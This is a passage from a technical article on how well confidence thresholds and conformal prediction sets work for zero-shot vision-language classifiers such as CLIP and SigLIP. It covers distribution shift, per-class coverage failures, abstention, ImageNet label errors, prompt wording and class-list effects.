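LAC uses the same probability cut-off for every image. APS (adaptive prediction sets) instead adds up the probabilities from the top class down to the true class $y$:

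$$s_y = \sum_{j:\,p_j \ge p_y} p_j.$$

If the true class of the second image is "lynx", its score is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. APS tends to return more classes when the classifier spreads its probability widely. RAPS adds a penalty for low-ranked classes to keep the sets smaller.

### Conformal coverage on average

Calibrating on photographs and testing on drawings breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies and the effect has to be measured. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) studied 17 pre-trained models, including several versions of CLIP, in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* On the four ImageNet variants, APS reached or nearly reached the target by returning larger sets, while LAC and RAPS returned smaller sets and fell further short. Most of these classifiers had a final layer trained on labelled images, so the result does not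 directly cover zero-shot CLIP.

Better calibration made the sets larger. With one such trained layer on CLIP, a temperature of $T = 1.1$ lowered the ECE on ImageNet from 2.70 to 1.63 but raised the average APS set size from 9.5 to 11.1 classes. The lowest conformal coverage for any class rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, an August 2026 audit by Sharma and Dutta, tests the zero-shot case. They calibrated CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with a 90% target, and kept the thresholds for the variants. The table gives the conformal coverage of APS:

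| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

Except on ImageNet-A, the averages stayed within about four points of the target. LAC did much worse, with 77–84% on Sketch and 29–45% on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A use only 200 classes, which makes the choice easier on those two datasets. Corruption also hurt some models more than others. At the strongest level of noise, blur and JPEG compression, APS averaged 86.6% for CLIP but 70.0% for SigLIP.

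CLIP's relative steadiness came with larger prediction sets. On Sketch, its sets averaged 26.7 classes, compared with 14.1 for OpenCLIP and 9.3 for SigLIP. CLIP spreads its probability more evenly, so APS has to include more classes to reach its probability threshold.

### The classes behind the average

The average of 86% doesn't show how much coverage varied between classes. On Sketch, which has about 50 drawings per class, Sharma and Dutta found that many classes fell far below the target. The worst classes had zero coverage, meaning the conformal set never contained the true class.

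With 50 drawings per class, some classes will look bad by chance. To allow for this, Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor that includes the true class exactly 90% of the time for every class. The worst class fell below 70% in only 2.5% of 10,000 simulations, so they used 70% as a floor. In the real results, more than 100 of the 1,000 classes (10–12%) fell below that floor, compared with 1–7% of classes on ImageNet-R.

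The failures mostly follow accuracy. When a model's top answer was right, the set contained the true class 97–99% of the time, but when it was wrong, only 65–75% of the time. CLIP is right about 48% of the drawings, so the average works out at roughly

$$0.48 \times 0.98 + 0.52 \times 0.75 \approx 0.86.$$

A class that CLIP nearly always gets wrong has few easy images to raise its average. On Sketch, classes with lower accuracy also tended to have lower conformal coverage, with a correlation of 0.68–0.72.

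A user who has only labelled photographs can't tell which classes will fail. Sharma and Dutta tried to predict the failures from each class's conformal coverage, accuracy, confidence and true-class probability on ordinary ImageNet, but the correlations were only 0.06–0.19. They leave open whether a more complicated combination of these measurements would work.

Larger models didn't remove the problem either. From the smallest SigLIP to the largest, accuracy on Sketch rose from 66% to 73%, but the share of classes below the floor stayed at 10–11%. Across six models trained on different collections of web data, the share was 10–15%. A DFN model had the highest share, although it was the second most accurate of the six on ImageNet. Raising the target to 99.9% didn't solve the problem, since CLIP's worst class still reached only 31% and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

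Some classes can have low coverage even without distribution shift. On StanfordCars, with calibration and test photographs from the same dataset, CLIP had 90% conformal coverage on average but 18% for the worst car model. On Food101, almost no classes fell below the coverage floor on clean photographs, but after heavy blurring, 52% did for OpenCLIP and 18% did for SigLIP. Checking each class on clean photographs can therefore miss failures that appear when the images change.

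### Attempts to repair the sets

One fix is to set a separate threshold for each class. With thresholds learned from ImageNet photographs, the worst class on ordinary ImageNet improved from about 20% to 52–55%. On Sketch, the worst class stayed at zero, because the threshold a class needs for photographs is a poor predictor of the one it needs for drawings.

*Conformal Prediction for Zero Shot Models* proposes a repair called Conf-OT, which uses unlabelled test images. It works in three steps:

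1. Put the class similarities of the calibration images and the test images into one table.
2. Rescale the table repeatedly so that every image has the same total weight and each class's total matches its frequency in the calibration set. This is a form of optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions.
3. Apply split conformal prediction to the rescaled values.

The rescaling treats calibration and test images alike, so if they were exchangeable before, they remain exchangeable. On 15 datasets, each calibrated and tested on its own images, Conf-OT kept conformal coverage at the 90% target. It reduced the average APS set from 9.9 to 7.6 classes and raised CLIP's accuracy from 63.8% to 66.7%.

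Sharma and Dutta then used Conf-OT with photographs for calibration and drawings for testing, which lies outside its guarantee. These are the results for CLIP on Sketch, with APS:

| Method | Labelled drawings needed | Conformal coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from ImageNet | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds from ImageNet | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
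| Conf-OT | none | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from Sketch | for every class | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT almost restores the average without labels and halves the average shortfall per class, but it leaves the worst class at zero. Sharma and Dutta also got zero for that class with the original authors' optimal-transport code.

Only labelled drawings helped the worst class, and they have to cover every class. With five labelled drawings per class, step 3 of the conformal procedure requires the sixth smallest of five scores. That score does not exist, so the prediction set has to include all 1,000 classes. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class reached only about 53%.

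### Abstaining when the set is large

The abstention rule in the previous section, which answers only when the set has at most five classes, treats a large set as a sign of doubt. Sharma and Dutta tested it on Sketch with the ImageNet threshold, along with a stricter limit of one class. The last column is ordinary accuracy, for a user who acts on the top class:

| Model and rule | Coverage | True class in the set | Top answer right |
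|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no abstention | 100% | 86% | 48% |
| CLIP, at most five classes | 47% | 88% | 69% |
| OpenCLIP, at most five classes | 62% | 90% | 73% |
| SigLIP, at most five classes | 74% | 90% | 77% |
| SigLIP, one class only | 41% | 92% | 92% |

For CLIP, abstaining raises accuracy by 21 points but conformal coverage by only 2. Accuracy on the withheld images works out to about 30%, so the rule does pick out hard ones. Coverage requires only that the true class be somewhere in the predicted set, which is the same as the top answer being correct only when the set contains a single class.

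Set size was no better than ordinary confidence for choosing which images to withhold. When Sharma and Dutta instead withheld the same number of images with the lowest top-class confidence, conformal coverage differed by no more than about a percentage point, and accuracy was slightly higher. A user who only wants to abstain can therefore skip the conformal step.

The rule also has no formal guarantee, even without distribution shift, because conformal prediction guarantees only the average over all images, and abstaining changes which images count. Suppose 60 of 100 images get small sets, which contain the true class 85% of the time, and 40 get large sets, which contain it 97.5% of the time. The average over all 100 images is the guaranteed 90%, but if the model answers only the images with small sets, their sets contain the true class just 85% of the time. On Sketch the original guarantee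 no longer applied, so the 88% is only what CLIP achieved on those drawings.

The rule also does not improve CLIP's predictions on the classes that failed. If CLIP rarely gives a small set to drawings of some class, the rule abstains on most of that class, and average accuracy rises because those failures are no longer counted. Sharma and Dutta give no worst-class figure for the answered images, but they describe the rule as abstaining on the hard classes rather than covering them.

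### Who gains from abstention

When trained classifiers abstain, accuracy gaps between groups can widen. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five image and text datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Because doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

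Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy did not always rise. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the task was identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

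Abstaining can lower accuracy on a group if the model makes many confident errors there. Jones and colleagues give each answer a signed margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. If most of a group's margins are negative, this can remove a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

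For example, suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for group A and at −0.5 for group B. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 31% |
| Coverage with abstention | 52% | 38% |
| Selective accuracy | 96% | 18% |

Jones and colleagues prove a more general version for symmetric margin distributions. If the distributions also meet a condition on their shape, the accuracy without abstention determines whether abstaining helps or hurts.

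They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but abstains without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. The gaps therefore came partly from the confidence scores, which favoured the groups that were already doing well, and not only from some groups being harder to begin with.

These classifiers learned their misleading features from labelled training data, and neither study measured whether abstention lowers accuracy on CLIP's weakest classes. But the conditions look similar, because CLIP is usually wrong about some classes on Sketch and a single threshold applies to every class.

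Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps by training the classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group, and abstention then helped all the groups. This method requires group labels for the training images, and zero-shot classification has no training step that could use them. A CLIP user can still label some new images from each class or group that matters and check coverage and selective accuracy separately for each.

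## How benchmark labels, prompts and class lists affect the measurements

Any check of selective accuracy compares the classifier's answers with benchmark labels, which can be wrong. The result also depends on the wording of the prompts, the names on the class list and the images used in pre-training.

### Wrong and incomplete labels

ImageNet gives each image one label, although many of its images show several objects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out that the label for such an image is only one of several equally valid descriptions, so a classifier can be marked wrong for a correct answer. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone, all of which are ImageNet classes. Other labels are wrong, such as "pier" for a suspension bridge.

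Both examples come from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), for which seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images using suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

Other studies give very different rates. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) checked 10,000 images and found only 150 whose label no annotator accepted, or 119 in a more detailed round. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which compares several relabelling studies, estimates a label error rate of about 20% in the validation set. The rates differ partly because the studies count different things. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate of multiple labels to an early instruction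 to mark every visible object. They dropped the instruction because annotators were labelling objects a few dozen pixels wide.

Even a low rate of wrong labels can make a 99% target impossible to verify. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong among the 1,000 images on which a classifier is most confident, and the classifier gets all 1,000 right. It will disagree with 20 labels, so its measured accuracy will be 98%. A stricter threshold won't help unless the images it keeps have cleaner labels. Even a perfect classifier would almost certainly fail the earlier test, which required 299 answers without an error, because the chance that 299 labels are all correct is $0.98^{299}$, or about 0.2%. At a label error rate of 1.2%, the lowest given above, the chance is about 3%.

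The most confident images probably have cleaner labels than the rest. One of the ImageNet-trained transformers that Galil and colleagues tested did reach 99% at 47% coverage, so it disagreed with at most 1% of those labels. But a model trained on ImageNet can also learn the dataset's labelling habits, which would make it look better than it is. Volkov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table gives accuracy on the images that show at least one ImageNet class:

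| Model | Trained on ImageNet labels | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | no | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| SigLIP2 | no | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | yes | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| EVA-02 | yes | 91.3 | 91.4 |

The new labels accept any valid class, which makes the task easier for every model, yet EVA-02 gains almost nothing. The original labels therefore favour a trained classifier over a zero-shot one.

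The same results show that at least 24% of SigLIP's apparent errors were correct answers. On about 4,150 images, the original label was wrong but another class was valid, and SigLIP named a valid class on about 1,720 of them. Scoring against the original labels gives roughly 7,280 errors, including these 1,720.

Human reviewers have found an even higher share of valid labels among the apparent errors of stronger models. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts inspected every remaining ImageNet mistake of the models under study. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that this review found nearly half of the apparent errors were valid alternative labels, but about 40% were mistakes that people could easily recognise.

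If these false errors have high confidence, as the ambiguous and mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did in Traub and colleagues' study, they raise the measured risk at low coverage, where AURC gives errors the most weight. Some false errors are unavoidable. *Flaws of ImageNet* describes groups of identical images in which every copy has a different label. A classifier gives every copy the same answer with the same confidence, so at most one copy in each group can count as right.

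A quick remedy is to recheck the labels of the confident errors, only 20 images in the example above. But this can only raise the measured accuracy, because it leaves unchecked the wrong labels that match the classifier's answers. It would be fairer to recheck a random sample of the accepted answers without showing the annotator the classifier's answers.

The ImageNet variants may have more label errors than ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found that when SigLIP2-g and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer, it was wrong 4.7% of the time on ImageNet, judged by the new labels, and contradicted the dataset's label 13.4% of the time on ImageNet-Sketch. They attribute the difference to wrong labels and estimate that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 drawings are mislabelled. This assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on drawings than on photographs, which seems doubtful because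 drawings are harder for both. Still, wrong labels could explain some of the class-level failures on Sketch.

### Prompt wording

CLIP assigned 96% of the "tusker" images to other elephant classes, such as "Asian elephant". Ge and colleagues blame the class name, which lacks the word "elephant" while the names of those other classes include it. Adding the word fixes such errors. A tusker is an elephant with large tusks, so "Asian elephant" may be a true description of some of these animals. The benchmark counts all of these answers as errors, although CLIP may have recognised the animal. Wording may also explain why CLIP assigned 91% of the "screw" images to "metal nail", since only the second name mentions metal.

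On 25.2% of ImageNet's validation images, CLIP's first answer was wrong but the right class was among its top five. Ge and colleagues attribute many of these errors to ambiguous class names.

Changing the wording also changes the classifier's confidence, even when its answer stays the same. In the tabby cat example, if a new prompt raised the similarity for "lynx" from 0.25 to 0.26, confidence in "tabby cat" would fall from 0.95 to 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would now abstain.

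When Sharma and Dutta replaced CLIP's 80 averaged prompts with a single one, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 48.3% to 46.1%, and the average APS set grew from 26.8 to 29.2 classes because the single prompt left the probabilities more spread out. The effect of changing prompts can be much larger on a small task. In Tang and Jacob's posture test, more descriptive prompts, such as "a person seated on a chair", lowered MetaCLIP 2's accuracy from 68.8% to 55.1% and that of OpenAI's CLIP from 71.2% to 52.6%.

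Accuracy varies so much between prompts that researchers may be tempted to choose the one that scores best on the benchmark. OpenAI wrote special prompts for several datasets, such as "a satellite photo of" for satellite images. Together, prompt design and averaging over several prompts raised accuracy by almost 5 points over bare class names across 36 datasets. The researchers acknowledged that, while developing CLIP, they had repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets, which often contain thousands of labelled images. They called this unrealistic for true zero-shot use.

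Suppose someone tries 20 prompts, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the labelled test images and reports that accuracy. They have then used the labels to build the classifier as well as to test it. Part of the winning prompt's lead is probably luck, and a user without labels couldn't have identified that prompt. Testing it on fresh images would remove the luck, but the choice would still depend on labels. In a zero-shot test, it is fairer to fix the prompt in advance or report the range of accuracies over several reasonable prompts.

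Some evidence suggests that general conclusions hold when the prompt changes. Tu and colleagues' single-prompt temperatures worked even for prompts written by a language model. In Sharma and Dutta's test, 11–13% of the Sketch classes still fell below the coverage floor when all three models used the same single prompt. But these results concern average calibration and the share of failing classes, and neither establishes that a threshold of 0.99 gives the same selective accuracy with a different prompt.

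### When the right class is missing

Softmax confidence is relative to the names on the list, so it can stay high when none of them is right. Suppose CLIP sees a photograph of a lynx, at its usual temperature of 0.01:

| Class | Similarity | Probability, full list | Probability without "lynx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | 0.30 | 0.982 | not listed |
| Tabby cat | 0.26 | 0.018 | 0.980 |
| Fox | 0.22 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
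| Beagle | 0.20 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

CLIP answers "lynx" with a confidence of 0.98 when given the full list, and "tabby cat" with a confidence of 0.98 when "lynx" is removed. Almost any threshold that accepts the right answer therefore also accepts the wrong one. The highest raw similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.26, but raw similarity varies too much between images to be a good score by itself.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested this on ImageNet by classifying every image twice. The first run used all 1,000 class names. The second left out the image's own class, so that every answer had to be wrong. They then measured how well confidence separated the right answers of the first run from the 50,000 forced errors of the second. The last column shows how many of the right answers survive a threshold at which 95% of the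 accepted answers are right, leaving aside the ordinary mistakes of the first run:

| Model | Accuracy with the full list (%) | AUROC | Right answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 79.7 | 3.4 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 79.0 | 3.4 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 81.0 | 8.3 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 81.0 | 2.2 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 82.8 | 5.0 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 83.9 | 10.5 |

A user who wanted to avoid the forced errors would have to give up nearly all of CLIP's right answers, even though its AUROC looks respectable. The SigLIP result, which the paper elsewhere gives as 5.2%, is disappointing. SigLIP's independent sigmoid scores can all be low when no name fits, but they were no better at rejecting these images than the other models' softmax scores.

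The last column probably exaggerates the problem, however. For CLIP, 3.4% is about 1,055 right answers, so at 95% precision the threshold can admit only about 55 of the 50,000 forced errors, many of which may be correct answers. Volkov and colleagues counted another valid label in a third of the images, and ImageNet also contains equivalent classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate labels. A cleaner test could use the 3.8% of ImageNet images in which Volkov and colleagues found no listed class.

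One possible remedy is to add decoy names to the class list and treat any image that matches one as unknown. Miller and colleagues tried 2,500 random strings of letters. About 30% of CLIP's forced errors matched a decoy, but CLIP's ordinary accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. The share of right answers kept at the 95% level also fell, from 3.4% to 1.6%. In some models, the errors that matched decoys were mainly low-confidence ones, which a threshold would have removed anyway.

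### When the list grows

Listing every conceivable class doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a photograph of a laptop has a similarity of 0.30 with "laptop" and 0.25 with "computer mouse", the only other name. Confidence in "laptop" is 0.993. If the user adds "notebook computer" and its similarity is also 0.30, the two names share the probability and each gets 0.498. In general, a new name that ties with the top class changes its probability from $p$ to

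$$\frac{p}{1+p},$$

which is about half when $p$ is close to 1. The classifier has become no less certain about what the picture shows, but a threshold of 0.9 now makes it abstain. If the new name scored slightly higher, CLIP would choose it, and a benchmark with one label per image would count an error. Adding up the probabilities of known synonyms before applying the threshold avoids both problems.

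CLIP can also confuse class names that are not synonyms. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five. CLIP classified 81.2% of the insect images correctly when choosing among the five insects, but only 57.0% when choosing among all 100 names. Averaged over lists of increasing length, accuracy fell by 21 points on medium-sized mammals but by only 0.5 points on flowers. Adding three names chosen to cause confusion also reduced accuracy severely.

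Some loss of accuracy is inevitable as class names are added, since a random guess is right 20% of the time with five names and 1% with 100. But Ren and colleagues attribute CLIP's losses to class vectors that lie too close together, rather than to a failure to match images with the new names. Miller and colleagues likewise found that adding related classes to ImageNet's list made CLIP-like models less accurate and worse at rejecting images whose class was not on the list.

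A threshold set for one class list may not suit another. Sharma and Dutta set conformal thresholds with 250 class names and then added the other 750, although every test image still belonged to one of the original classes. Conformal coverage fell from 90% to about 78–80% with LAC, but by at most 3.7 percentage points with APS. Extra names take some probability away from the true class, which can push that class's probability below LAC's fixed cut-off. The APS score changes little if most new names rank below the true class.

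With a fixed threshold on the maximum softmax probability, adding class names tends to lower coverage even where the answers stay the same. Removing names tends to raise coverage, and the classifier may accept answers it used to withhold.

The temperature seems to transfer between class lists better than a threshold does. Tu and colleagues also fitted the temperature on broad categories and tested it on narrow ones, and the reverse. Calibration error fell considerably in both directions, though not quite as far as when the fitting and test categories were at the same level. Both tests kept the true class in the list. A temperature could not fix the lynx example anyway, because a value high enough to lower confidence in the wrong answer would lower confidence in the right answer about equally.

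### What the model saw in pre-training

Some of CLIP's pre-training images may also be in the test sets. OpenAI looked for near-duplicates in 35 datasets and compared accuracy on the overlapping images with accuracy on the rest. It found no overlap in nine datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. Removing the duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest apparent gain from overlap was 0.6 points, on the bird dataset Birdsnap. Country211, which asks where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap (21.5%) but gained only 0.2 points, perhaps because the training captions often didn't mention the location.

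OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses in this analysis. It couldn't check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images, and the overlapping images might be easier or harder than the others for reasons unrelated to the overlap.

The analysis also covers accuracy when the classifier answers everything, but a small overlap could matter more at low coverage. If 2.2% of the test images are duplicates and all of them receive very high confidence, they make up 22% of the answers at 10% coverage. If CLIP then gets every duplicate and 90% of the other answers right, selective accuracy would be 92.2%, about two points higher than a user with new photographs should expect. The small effects on accuracy make a large bias unlikely, but a direct check would have to compare the confidence of duplicates with that of other images.

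A test image can be new while its subject is very familiar. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the pre-training data of various models. For each concept, they searched the captions for its name, used an image-tagging model to find it in the pictures, and counted the image-caption pairs in which both searches succeeded. Among CLIP models trained on four public datasets, zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this count:

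$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10}(\text{number of pairs}).$$

Each further gain of $\beta$ therefore requires ten times as many examples. If going from 100 to 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by 10 points, the next 10 points would take 10,000 pairs.

Common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data, but this doesn't fully explain why models classify them more accurately. Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on a collection of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the test sets had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more common concepts. The same relation held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. Rare concepts may still be harder for other reasons, since many are species that look alike.

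More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called *Let It Wag!* from about 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird". All 40 CLIP models they tested did much worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. This included models trained on private data, such as OpenAI's, though the gap seemed to be smaller for stronger models.

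Lower accuracy on rare concepts would do little harm to selective prediction if confidence fell too. A photograph of a tropical kingbird might be almost equally similar to the names of several birds, so CLIP would have low confidence and abstain. But if CLIP has hardly learned what "tropical kingbird" means, the effect may be the same as leaving the name off the list. The name of a more common bird could then score much higher than the others, as "tabby cat" did in the lynx example, and CLIP would give the wrong answer with confidence above the threshold.

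Udandarao and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, and the published ECE figures for CLIP cover whole datasets, so it seems nobody has yet tested which outcome is more common. *Let It Wag!* would suit such a test because it has about 450 images per concept and hand-checked labels.
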